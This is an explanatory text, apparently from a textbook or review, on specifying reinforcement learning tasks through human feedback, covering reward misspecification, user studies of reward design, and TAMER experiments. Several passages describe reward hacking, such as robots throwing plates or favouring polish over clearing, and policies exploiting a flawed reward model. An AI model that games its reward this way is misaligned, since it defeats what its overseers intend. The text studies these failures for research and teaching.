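# Specifying tasks by human feedback when no reward function exists

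## Tasks without a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes classical reinforcement learning as taking the decision about what earns the reward as given. This is natural in games, which already keep score, and workable where engineers can measure what they care about, such as energy use or collisions. But most of what people would want from a household robot or a software assistant comes with no score, and they usually cannot write one. An alternative is for a person to watch the system and say what was good or bad, so that the system can work out the task from those judgements.

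### A robot clears a table

A one-armed robot might have the job of clearing a dinner table. Its *state* at any moment includes where the dishes are, where the arm is, and whether the gripper holds anything. The robot picks an *action*, such as moving the arm left or closing the gripper, which leads to a new state, though not always the expected one, because plates can slip. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and learning means changing the policy.

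The *reward function* sets the direction of those changes. It gives a number to each situation or action, for instance 1 whenever a dish arrives in the sink and 0 the rest of the time. The robot tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a plate will reach the sink ten steps from now. With a discount factor of 0.99, that plate adds about 0.90 to the return, with 0.9 about 0.35, and with 0 nothing. At 0, a robot with an empty gripper gets the same return from reaching for the plate as from standing still, since neither earns a reward on the current step. It can still learn to clear the table, but only if someone rewards the reaching itself. The method in *TAMER*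 (Knox and Stone, 2008) works this way. It learns from a trainer's approval and disapproval, and assumes that the trainer has already considered what each action leads to.

A reward of 1 per dish is a bad one because a robot that throws plates into the sink earns as much per plate as one that carries them, and earns it sooner. So the owner adds a penalty of 5 for each breakage and 0.01 for each second the job takes. With these penalties and no discounting, the robot should accept a one-in-ten chance of breaking a glass whenever the risk saves more than 50 seconds. The owner may never have thought about that trade-off, and few people could say whether it is right.

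The *intended objective* is what the owner wants, whether or not they can state it. The count of dishes in the sink is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that objective. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the intended objective and the reward the system trains on. *Reward hacking* is behaviour, such as throwing the plates, that earns a high reward without achieving the intended objective.

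### The same task with the reward removed

Researchers write the set-up as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, T, \gamma, D, R)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another, $D$ gives the probabilities of the starting states (how the table looks when dinner ends), and $R$ is the reward function. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. Together, the six parts determine which policies are best, though those policies may be hard to find.

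In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote MDP\R for a Markov decision process without its reward function, $(S, A, T, \gamma, D)$. Their example was highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb, choice of lane and more. A reward function would need an exact weight for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for "driving well". They added that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's personal happiness, but hard to express as a function of the states that the computer has.

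In an MDP\R, which has no reward function, no policy is better than any other. Clearing a table and ignoring it are equally good until someone supplies a standard. Abbeel and Ng took the standard from an expert's demonstrations. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, removed $R$ so that the trainer's feedback alone would decide what counts as good behaviour. An *undefined task* is therefore an MDP\R plus a person who can tell whether the task is done well or badly. The approach depends on this person, although the formalism does not include them.

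The formalism also obscures some decisions that the designer makes and the person giving feedback cannot, such as the choice of states and actions. If the state description leaves out whether a glass is half full, no amount of feedback will teach the robot to leave half-full glasses alone. Knox and Stone (2009) write that the trainer can teach any behaviour that the system's model can represent. The discount factor also stays in the tuple, although there is nothing to discount until feedback arrives. Knox and Stone (2014) note in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that the designer chooses this too.

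### The argument for feedback

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, observe that control systems such as personal robots and autonomous vehicles often serve end users who can't program. They argue that learning from approval and disapproval gives these users "the ability to specify correct behavior" and lets them fit a robot to their own demands. They also claim that such feedback speeds up learning on tasks that already have a coded objective. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people's expectations of physical machines are high and "often difficult to articulate", and that non-programmers need to customise what the machines do. Relying on end users to program them therefore "seems destined to fail". As evidence that simple signals can be enough, they point to animal trainers,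 who have taught animals to guide the blind and find mines with little more than reward and punishment.

Four premises sit inside this argument, and they are not equally secure.

Many goals are easier to recognise than to write down or demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors and it is not clear how to construct one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute the difficulty to the user having only an implicit understanding of the objective. Demonstrating the task avoids having to write down the goal, but a person cannot easily show a machine with many joints and a very non-human body how to move.

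The next premise is that end users want different things. One owner wants the table cleared by nine, and another wants the coffee cups left until the guests go home. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) states formally that the way an environment responds to actions is often fairly stable, while the reward function varies with each user's goals, so designers generally cannot fix it in advance. The argument depends on this premise more than its brief treatment suggests. If everyone wanted the same thing, a manufacturer could pay experts to write one good reward function and ship it with every robot, and no owner would have to teach anything.

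Most end users cannot program, and this literature gives that reason the most prominence, but it probably explains less of the difficulty than it appears to. Knox and Stone complained in 2008 that programming, then the main way of passing human knowledge to learning systems, was open only to a small, technically trained part of the population. But Abbeel and Ng could program, and they still had trouble specifying a reward function for driving. A tool that turned any sentence into correct code would remove the coding barrier, but a robot's owner would still have to decide how many seconds of delay are acceptable to avoid breaking a glass.

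The weakest premise is that judging behaviour takes less skill than coding it or performing it. Knox and Stone asserted this in 2008, and in 2014 they still wrote "we speculate" when they said that feedback requires less task expertise than demonstration. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, offer the analogy of a sports coach, who helps professional athletes without being able to match them. The analogy supports the claim that judging takes less physical ability than performing, but a good coach still knows a great deal about the sport, whereas an end user may know very little about the task.

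Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note that checking a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, but they think evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) are less hopeful. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they class people's poor evaluation of difficult tasks as a fundamental limitation, one that persists even when the evaluator has perfect information and plenty of time. The assumption seems safe for clearing a table but may well be false for checking a long computer program.

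Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that the user has something worth conveying and can express it with little effort. The system still has to infer the task from the user's signals. Leike and colleagues separately assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough.

### From what someone wants to what the system does

Casper and colleagues divide learning from human feedback into three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising a policy against the reward model. A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts the feedback a trainer would give, and it stands in for the reward function that nobody wrote. It saves a lot of labour, because the system can practise against the model for thousands of hours while the trainer judges only a small sample. Putting the person's side in as well gives a chain with four links:

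intended objective → trainer's judgement → recorded feedback → reward model → policy

Meaning can drop out at any of them.

The *trainer*, meaning whoever gives the feedback, has a limited view of the robot's behaviour, so the trainer's judgement can differ from the intended objective. If the owner checks the robot's work from a photograph of the tabletop, they may approve a bare table when the dishes are on the floor outside the frame. Casper and colleagues describe the general problem that if the trainer does not see everything that matters, no function of what the trainer sees can express whether the behaviour was desirable. The gap between the judgement and the intended objective is wider when the trainer is a paid contractor instead of the owner, because the contractor has never heard about the coffee cups.

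The judgement then has to be recorded as data, either as *evaluative feedback*, such as a press of a "good" or "bad" button, or as a *comparison*, in which the person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained their systems on comparisons. Both forms record much less than the person had in mind. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual human delay in giving feedback at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so if a robot makes several decisions a second, praise for setting a plate down gently can be credited to the jerk of the arm that came next. Designers can correct for a typical delay, but they have a harder time telling what a press meant, because "better than last time" and "exactly right" are both recorded as +1.

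A reward model can fit every recorded judgement and still learn the wrong lesson. Say the owner approved of ten clearings, and in all ten the robot had also wiped the table until it shone. The data cannot settle whether the owner cares about dishes or about shine. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this kind of error in one line:

$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s$$

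The learned reward $r$ combines $q$, how acceptable the result really is, with $s$, a spurious feature that correlated with approval in the data. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the learned reward matches the real standard.

A made-up example illustrates the last link, where the policy maximises $r$. Let $\alpha$ be 0.7. A careful clearing that leaves the table dull has $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$, for a learned reward of 0.69. A sloppy clearing with a brilliant polish has $q = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for 0.72, so the robot learns the sloppy clearing. The model would have picked the better clearing in most pairs, but maximising its reward leads the policy to behaviour that the model overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the same effect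 as a change in the data. The trainer judged the behaviour of an early policy, but the optimised policy behaves differently, and a model that is accurate on the old behaviour may not be accurate on the new.

Not every system has all four links. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from feedback, without a reward model. This removes one possible source of error but makes failures harder to diagnose. Leike and colleagues argue that with a separate reward model, a developer can ask whether the system learned the wrong goal or learned the right goal and pursued it badly.

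Feedback therefore moves the specification problem from the programmer to the trainer. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues accept that evaluating an outcome is often easier than specifying it, but warn that a reward model can be misspecified too, sometimes because of the feedback itself. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Serena Booth and Julie Shah go further and argue that human feedback alone is not enough to guarantee alignment and may introduce undesirable behaviour.

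A trainer who sees the robot throwing plates can object immediately, without knowing which number was wrong. But anyone can read a coded penalty of 5 and dispute it, while the standard behind a button press is known only to the trainer. How much a non-programmer gains on balance depends on the task and the trainer. The eight cases that follow, from hand-written rewards to chat assistants, test this.

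## Reward functions written by experts and by novices

Advocates of human feedback consider code the wrong tool for specifying tasks, mainly because end users cannot write it. Two user studies tested this. In one, about half of a group trained in reinforcement learning wrote a wrong reward function for a very small game. In the other, members of the public filled in a table of scores for a robot and did about as well as when they listed its goals, or better.

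### Trial and error among practitioners

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest one by trial and error, which meant writing a reward, training a system on it, and changing the numbers if they didn't like the result. Fifteen had started from a function that someone else had written. Seven had removed a loophole that the system was exploiting, and only four reported no poor behaviour after training.

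Eighteen of the 24 experts judged their reward function by watching the trained system. Experts therefore already rely on recognising good and bad behaviour on sight, the same ability end users need to give feedback, but they must also turn that judgement into numbers.

Much of the tinkering is about speed. An exact reward is often *sparse*, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and a system may run for a long time before it earns anything. Designers therefore add points for intermediate steps, which they call *reward shaping*. This can change the task by accident, although safe methods exist. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, describe the best-known one, which gives every state a "potential" $\Phi$ and adds this to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

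$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an endless run, the additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every run from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of behaviours does not change. Practitioners seem to use this result little. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that, of eight autonomous driving papers that shaped their rewards, none used a recognised safe method and only two acknowledged the shaping.

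### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour with a game called Hungry Thirsty to see what trial and error would produce. The learning program, called the *agent*, is on a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. On each of 200 steps, it can move one square, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning on each later step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The best policy is easy to describe. The agent should go and drink when it is thirsty, and otherwise go and eat.

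The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | $a$ | $b$ |
| Not hungry | $c$ | $d$ |

The true score of the game, written as $[a, b, c, d]$, is $[0, 0, 1, 1]$. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, so participants didn't need to add anything to it, but 97% of them shaped their rewards.

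Calling this group experts is slightly generous, because passing a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. The group consisted of 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. But they had good conditions, since they could train several agents, watch them play and read graphs of their progress, and the ten best entries earned a bonus. The researchers also shrank the grid after watching the first 12 participants struggle with a 6 by 6 version.

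Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for $[0, 0, 1, 1]$ did. They computed each policy from the known reward and game rules, so a failure points to the submitted numbers (or the discount factor, which participants also chose) rather than to poor learning. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed with them as far apart as possible. The headline figure, that 53% of experts wrote a reward that did not encode the task, comes from this hardest layout. That standard is strict but reasonable, since participants were told in the instructions that the corners were random.

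### How a sensible ranking goes wrong

The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the notes suggest why so many failed. Most (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good each one was to be in, then gave better conditions higher numbers. One of them, P25, reasoned that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger and wrote $[-1, 0.3, -0.35, 1]$, a reward under which the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

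Many people would agree with most of P25's ranking if they judged each moment on its own. But a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards, so a small reward that the agent can collect on every step may add up to more than a large one that it has to walk to reach.

A made-up reward shows the arithmetic. Suppose a designer gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry only, and 1 for either fed condition, and suppose food and water are six moves apart. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.8 per step. An agent that plays the game properly eats until it becomes thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, then walks to the water, drinks, and walks back:

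| Part of the round trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating until thirst returns | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Walking to the water, hungry and thirsty | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| Drinking and walking back, hungry only | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Whole trip | 23 | 0.42 | 9.6 |

An agent that eats averages about 0.42 reward per step, roughly half of what it gets by never eating. This is an overestimate, because the table leaves out the possibility that thirst returns on the walk back. If the agent sometimes has to turn round and drink again, the average falls to about 0.28.

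The designer could lower the 0.8, but the right value depends on the map. Let $b$ be the reward for being hungry only, and let $T$ be the average number of steps per round trip that the agent spends hungry and thirsty. Compared with staying at the water, a round trip gains $1 - b$ on each of the ten fed steps and loses $1 + b$ on each of the $T$ thirsty ones, so the two policies break even when

$$b = \frac{10 - T}{10 + T}$$

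If interrupted walks are counted, $T$ is about 4 when food and water are three moves apart, 10 when they are six apart and 17 when they are nine apart. The reward for being hungry only must then stay below about 0.4, 0 and −0.3 respectively. A designer cannot find these limits by judging how pleasant each condition is. They could easily choose a value that works at three moves, the shortest distance on the study's small grid, but fails at nine, the longest. This fits the drop from 25 valid rewards to 14.

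Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". P23's own reward function, $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]$, nevertheless gives 0.5 for that condition, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

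The error also appears outside toy games. Knox imagines a car that earns 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. If it crashes after four stretches, its return is 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. Knox recommends rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. A reward of −1 per step until the goal adds up to minus the time taken, so maximising it means arriving sooner. If an agent instead earns 1 for each move towards the goal, without discounting, it could collect reward forever by stepping back and forth.

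This diagnosis only partly supports using feedback. A person with a "good" and a "bad" button naturally scores the current moment, and Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Stone had found a similar short-sighted habit in lay trainers. A designer who adds up button presses as if they were ordinary rewards may therefore repeat the experts' mistake.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can describe the task correctly and still be a poor choice, because some algorithms learn from it much more slowly than others. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* when a designer has tuned it to one algorithm or group of settings and another reward would do better across a wider range of algorithms or settings.

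To check how much the settings matter, they first trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, using one algorithm with several discount factors. They ranked the reward functions by how many fed steps the agents achieved. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With the reward function $[-1, -1, -1, 0.1]$, agents averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps over their whole training at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

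The experts' rewards showed the same sensitivity. P20 tried $[-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 1]$, which gave about 138,000 fed steps over 5,000 training games, or about 28 per game, when the researchers ran it with the DDQN algorithm. P20 then submitted $[-5, 15, 5, 100]$, which gave about 1,000 fed steps with the same algorithm, or one every five games.

By the main measure, 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted, excluding anyone who had tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in the easiest layout. This measure is rather easy to meet, because it counts someone as overfitting if any earlier reward they tried beat their final choice by 20,000 fed steps on any one of three algorithms. In their appendix, Booth and colleagues also average performance over the three algorithms before comparing rewards, and by that measure 11 of 24 experts (46%) overfitted. The lower figure seems safer to quote,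 though it is still large for a game with four numbers to set.

For an end user, this may be a worse obstacle than the programming. A household robot's owner who wrote a reward function by trial and error would be fitting it to a learning algorithm they cannot see, and it might stop working well when the manufacturer changed that algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest that practitioners write two reward functions, one to state the task and a second to help the algorithm learn. The statement of the task would then be more stable, but somebody would still have to write the second function.

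### Goals and rewards from non-experts

If trained people write reward functions this badly, untrained people would probably do much worse. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, expected them at least to do worse with rewards than with *goals*. A goal here is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the destination". Planning software often takes instructions in this form, which is close to how people ordinarily talk about tasks.

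The study had 30 main participants, recruited online. Fifteen wrote specifications, and the other 15 predicted behaviour from specifications that the researchers supplied. The study used three domains: a robot that carries a suitcase around a workspace, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that has to deliver a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each domain had about six or seven facts and four or five actions.

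Participants who wrote specifications watched a video of the target behaviour. They then described it once as a goal, by choosing facts, and once as a reward, by filling in a table with a score for each pair of a fact and an action. For example, they might give 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Neither format required writing code. The researchers marked a goal as correct if it matched the facts the behaviour was meant to achieve. To check a reward, they computed the best behaviour under the participant's scores and compared it with the video.

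They also sorted the correct answers by whether they were underspecified or overspecified. A specification is *underspecified* if some other behaviour would satisfy it equally well. The extreme case is a table of zeros, under which every behaviour is equally good. A specification is *overspecified* if it determines the behaviour but a shorter specification would too. An underspecified reward allows unexpected behaviour, including reward hacking, while an overspecified one may rule out a better way of doing the job that the user hadn't thought of.

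After the main study, Rani and colleagues ran two follow-up studies on specification. In one, five participants watched videos that showed when a fact stopped being true. In the other, 15 participants worked only on the suitcase task and scored each fact alone instead of each pair of fact and action.

| | Correct and minimal | Correct but overspecified | Correct but underspecified | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
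| Main study, goals | 4% | 13% | – | 82% |
| Main study, rewards | 2% | 36% | 9% | 53% |
| Clearer videos, goals | 0% | 73% | – | 27% |
| Clearer videos, rewards | 0% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Scores for facts alone, goals | 0% | 67% | – | 33% |
| Scores for facts alone, rewards | 0% | 67% | 0% | 33% |

(The dashes are there because the researchers counted a goal with missing facts as incorrect.)

In the main study, participants wrote correct rewards 47% of the time and correct goals only 18% of the time. Most of that gap probably comes from a misunderstanding. Participants listed facts that had been true along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. A goal that includes such a fact cannot be met, because the fact conflicts with the rest of the goal. A reward table can include it without this conflict, because points for holding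 the suitcase can describe a stage of the job. When the videos in a follow-up showed facts becoming false, correct goals rose to 73%, slightly above the 67% for rewards. Each follow-up had only 15 answers per format, too few to show that the two formats are equally good, but the results don't suggest that goals are much easier to get right.

Rani and colleagues also infer from the facts-alone version that including actions had helped people write rewards. This seems doubtful, because participants wrote correct rewards more often without actions (67% against 47%). That version also used only one of the three domains, so the figures are hard to compare.

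Participants still disliked writing rewards. In the main study they rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and they took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier to specify. They also rated their own performance higher on goals (14.2 against 10.2), even though their goals were correct less than half as often as their rewards, so choosing a format by user satisfaction would have led to more errors.

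Reading a specification was much easier than writing one. Participants in the prediction group saw a goal or a reward table and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, with no significant difference in time or mental demand. Most still called goals more intuitive.

### What is left of the claim that users cannot write rewards

Given a form to fill in, ordinary participants produced a correct reward function between about half and two-thirds of the time. That rate would be too low for instructing a self-driving car, but it is too high to fit the claim that people without technical training simply cannot write reward functions. The participants did not program, because the researchers had already chosen the facts and actions and built the form. MacGlashan and colleagues may therefore still be right that relying on end users to program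 is destined to fail, though language models can now write much of the code.

The two studies set different tasks, so their matching success rates are a coincidence. 47% of the experts' rewards worked in the hardest layout of Hungry Thirsty, and 47% of the non-experts' rewards were correct in the main study. An expert's reward had to work for every placement of food and water, in a world where the agent became thirsty at random, while a non-expert's had to reproduce one video from one starting point. Not all the non-experts were complete novices. Of the 15 who wrote specifications in the main study, seven had taken a computer science course and five had taken one on AI.

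Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and point to the small, fully predictable worlds as a limit. A participant could look through all six or seven facts, but a real kitchen has far too many for that. Because nothing happened by chance, participants never had to decide how much weight to give a risk. Most importantly for the case for feedback, they copied a behaviour the researchers had chosen, so they never had to work out what they themselves wanted, which was the part Abbeel and Ng found hard about driving.

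The study also had no feedback condition. No published experiment appears to have asked the same people to specify the same sequential task both by writing a reward and by giving feedback, then compared the resulting behaviour on a common measure. The claim that feedback works better for non-programmers than written rewards therefore rests on indirect evidence.

The closest comparison among non-programmers is *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), in which 37 people built a filter for unwanted YouTube comments in three ways: labelling examples, writing rules, and describing their preferences to a language model. Each person first labelled 100 comments, which the researchers used to score the filters, and then had 15 minutes per method. Describing preferences generally produced the best filters fastest. But participants found labelling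 easiest when their preferences were intuitive and hard to define, and rules easiest when they wanted to block a particular topic or event. With all three methods, they found it hard to refine a filter after the first version.

Labelling a comment resembles evaluative feedback, so the result somewhat supports the idea that people can judge what they cannot define. It also suggests that a plain description may work better than labels or rules when people do know what they want. Neither conclusion applies directly to robots. A filter classifies each comment separately, so its author never has to consider how scores add up over time, which the Hungry Thirsty experts got wrong.

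Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *Interactive Reward Tuning*. They keep a written reward but let the user adjust its weights by exploring a visual overview of candidate behaviours. They argue that asking for one pairwise comparison after another wastes people's ability to judge whole groups of options at once.

Muslimani and colleagues tested a different combination on 11 practitioners, again with Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners saw two reward functions at a time and had to choose the one that better fitted a domain expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. Looking at the numbers alone, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Then the researchers added a score for how well each reward's ranking of the runs agreed with the expert's. When there are no ties, the score is

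$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. Suppose a driving reward gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected return of 4, which puts it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. If they agree with the reward on the other five of the six pairs, the score is $(5 - 1)/6$, or about 0.67.

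With this score on the screen, the practitioners' success rate rose to 93%. They could already consult the expert's ranking and the video clips, so the score added no information about what the expert wanted and only saved them from doing the adding up themselves. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the game's true score instead of asking a person. The ranking therefore contained none of the mistakes or changes of mind that a human judge would bring, and the researchers' timings left out the work of producing it.

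## A robot trained by approval and disapproval

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") treats a trainer's "good" or "bad" as a complete judgement of what the system has just done, and chooses the action it predicts the trainer will like most. Because it never adds the scores up, it avoids the mistake made by the experts who failed at Hungry Thirsty, who scored each moment on its own but gave the scores to algorithms that summed them. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2008 as a method that people without technical training could use, and recruited some to try it.

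### From a button press to an action

The trainer watches the system act and presses one button for approval (+1) or another for disapproval (−1). Faster pressing makes the signal stronger. The software has to work out which action the trainer meant, because the system may already be doing something else by the time the trainer reacts.

Knox and Stone solve this *credit assignment* problem by assuming a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. Each recent action gets a share of the press equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

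$$c = \int_{t_{\text{end}}}^{t_{\text{start}}} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is the distribution of delays, and the action ran from $t_{\text{start}}$ to $t_{\text{end}}$ seconds before the press. The shares of one press add up to 1.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER in 2013 on a wheeled robot called Nexi, and assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds were equally likely. An action's share is then the time it spent inside that window, divided by 0.6 seconds. Suppose Nexi spends 2.5 seconds turning right towards a box and then starts to move forward. The trainer liked the turn, but presses the approval button 0.4 seconds after it ended:

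| Action | When it happened | Time inside the window | Share of the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning right | 2.9 to 0.4 seconds before the press | 0.4 seconds | 0.67 |
| Moving forward | 0.4 seconds before the press until the press | 0.2 seconds | 0.33 |

If we ignore two minor settings of the algorithm, the press produces two training examples. One labels turning right 0.67 when the box is off to the right, and the other labels moving forward 0.33 when the box is straight ahead. The forward movement gets some praise the trainer didn't intend.

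From such examples, the software fits a reward model $\hat{H}(s, a)$, which predicts the trainer's feedback for action $a$ in state $s$. This is supervised learning, the same kind of problem as predicting a house price from past sales. Nexi's model finds the most similar past situations in which the robot took the same action and averages their labels, after shrinking each one towards zero according to how different the situation was. The robot then takes the action with the highest prediction:

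$$a = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s, a)$$

If Nexi had only the two examples above, it would turn right again whenever the box was off to the right. It would probably also turn right when the box was straight ahead. If that situation differs from the first by half the range seen so far, the label for turning shrinks by a quarter to 0.5, which is still higher than the 0.33 for moving forward. The trainer would have to press the disapproval button to stop Nexi from turning.

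That correction also leads a TAMER system to try new actions. Most reinforcement learning algorithms explore by acting at random some of the time. With TAMER, disapproval lowers the prediction for one action until another action has a higher prediction, and the system tries that one instead. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their experiments, but they note that it fails when there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

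A trainer who presses nothing might be satisfied or might have stopped paying attention, so the 2009 version of the software skipped those moments. A later version, which Knox and Stone used in 2014, updated the model at every step and treated silence as a label of 0.

### Tetris and mountain car

Knox and Stone first tried TAMER on Tetris, where the player stacks falling pieces to complete and clear lines. Five of the trainers knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. None of them learned how the program represented the game. Each had two practice runs before the run that counted. The program placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer could judge each placement before the next. The software therefore did not need to divide the feedback among several placements.

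By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
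| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned by far the fastest at the start, but its final performance was well below the best. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the program further. Knox and Stone suspected that the way the software updated its model, or the model itself, limited its performance, probably more than the trainers' patience did. The model was a simple weighted sum, which might be able to represent a very good way of playing but not a trainer's feedback.

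The second test was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car took an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one individually. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers responded 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after an action, so they spread each press over three or four actions. Nineteen people each trained the car for three runs of 20 attempts, with the first run as practice.

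Knox and Stone compared the human-trained cars with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that loses a point for every step before the car reaches the goal. They tuned one copy of the algorithm to do well over 3 attempts and another to do well over 20. On average, the human-trained cars beat the first copy throughout. They beat the second for about five attempts, after which it did about as well as they did. Cars with the five best trainers consistently beat both copies, while cars with the five worst did somewhat worse than the copy tuned for 20 attempts.

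The four mountain car trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better. This gives some support to the claim that lay people can use the method, though four people are too few to show that technical background makes no difference. Knox and Stone gave a similar caution about their Tetris groups, which they separated only to show that the method was accessible.

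Both games already had a score, and Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for the highest one, so the results show how quickly people can teach an objective that someone else has defined. Experts had also done a good deal of work in advance. In Tetris, the software described the board with 22 numbers that earlier researchers had found useful, such as column heights and the number of holes, and chose each piece's final position from a ready-made list. The trainers only had to teach it how much each number mattered.

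When a task has a score, it makes sense to use both the score and human feedback. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call human feedback rich but flawed and coded reward poor but flawless. In the mountain car task, they tested eight ways of using a trainer's reward model to guide a program that also learned from the score, and several worked better than either signal alone. Coded reward is flawless only by definition, since it can be misspecified. Knox and Stone also required the trainer's influence to fade over time, so that the coded reward would eventually determine what the program learned. This is sensible for mountain car, but it doesn't help with a task that has no score.

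### Five behaviours for one robot

The Nexi experiment came closer to an undefined task. Knox and colleagues gave the robot four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward and stay still. The robot received the distance and angle to an object that the trainer could move around the room. The trainer held a slide-presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. A third button switched learning on and off, and a fourth stopped the robot for safety.

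The robot had no score for any of the five behaviours that it learned:

| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, approach it and stop just in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
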